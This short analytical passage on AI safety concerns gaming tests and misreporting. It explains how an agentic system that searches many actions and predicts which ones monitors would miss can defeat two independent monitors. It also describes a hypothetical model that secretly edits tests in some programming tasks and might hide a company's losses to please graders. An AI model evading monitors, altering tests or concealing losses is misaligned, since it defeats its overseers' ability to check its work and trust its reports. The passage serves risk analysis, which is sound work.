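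Agency also changes how much we can rely on safeguards. Suppose two independent monitors each miss one harmful action in 100. A faulty program that makes harmful mistakes at random will get past both about once in 10,000 mistakes. A system that is trying to get past them can consider many actions before it takes one. If it considers 10,000 harmful actions and can tell which ones the monitors would miss, it has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that gets past both, and it can then use that action every time. The monitors' error rates are the same in both cases, so an engineer who knew only those rates and the system's abilities could not tell which estimate to use.

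Developers can assess some of a model's risks by recording what it does, without deciding whether it has goals. They might find that it secretly edits the tests in 3 per cent of programming tasks. They can rely on that figure when planning for similar tasks. To predict how the model will behave in a different job, such as managing a company's accounts, they also need to know why it edits tests. If this is a habit learned from programming exercises, it probably won't affect the accounts. If the model is trying to satisfy whoever grades its work, we should expect it to hide losses as well.
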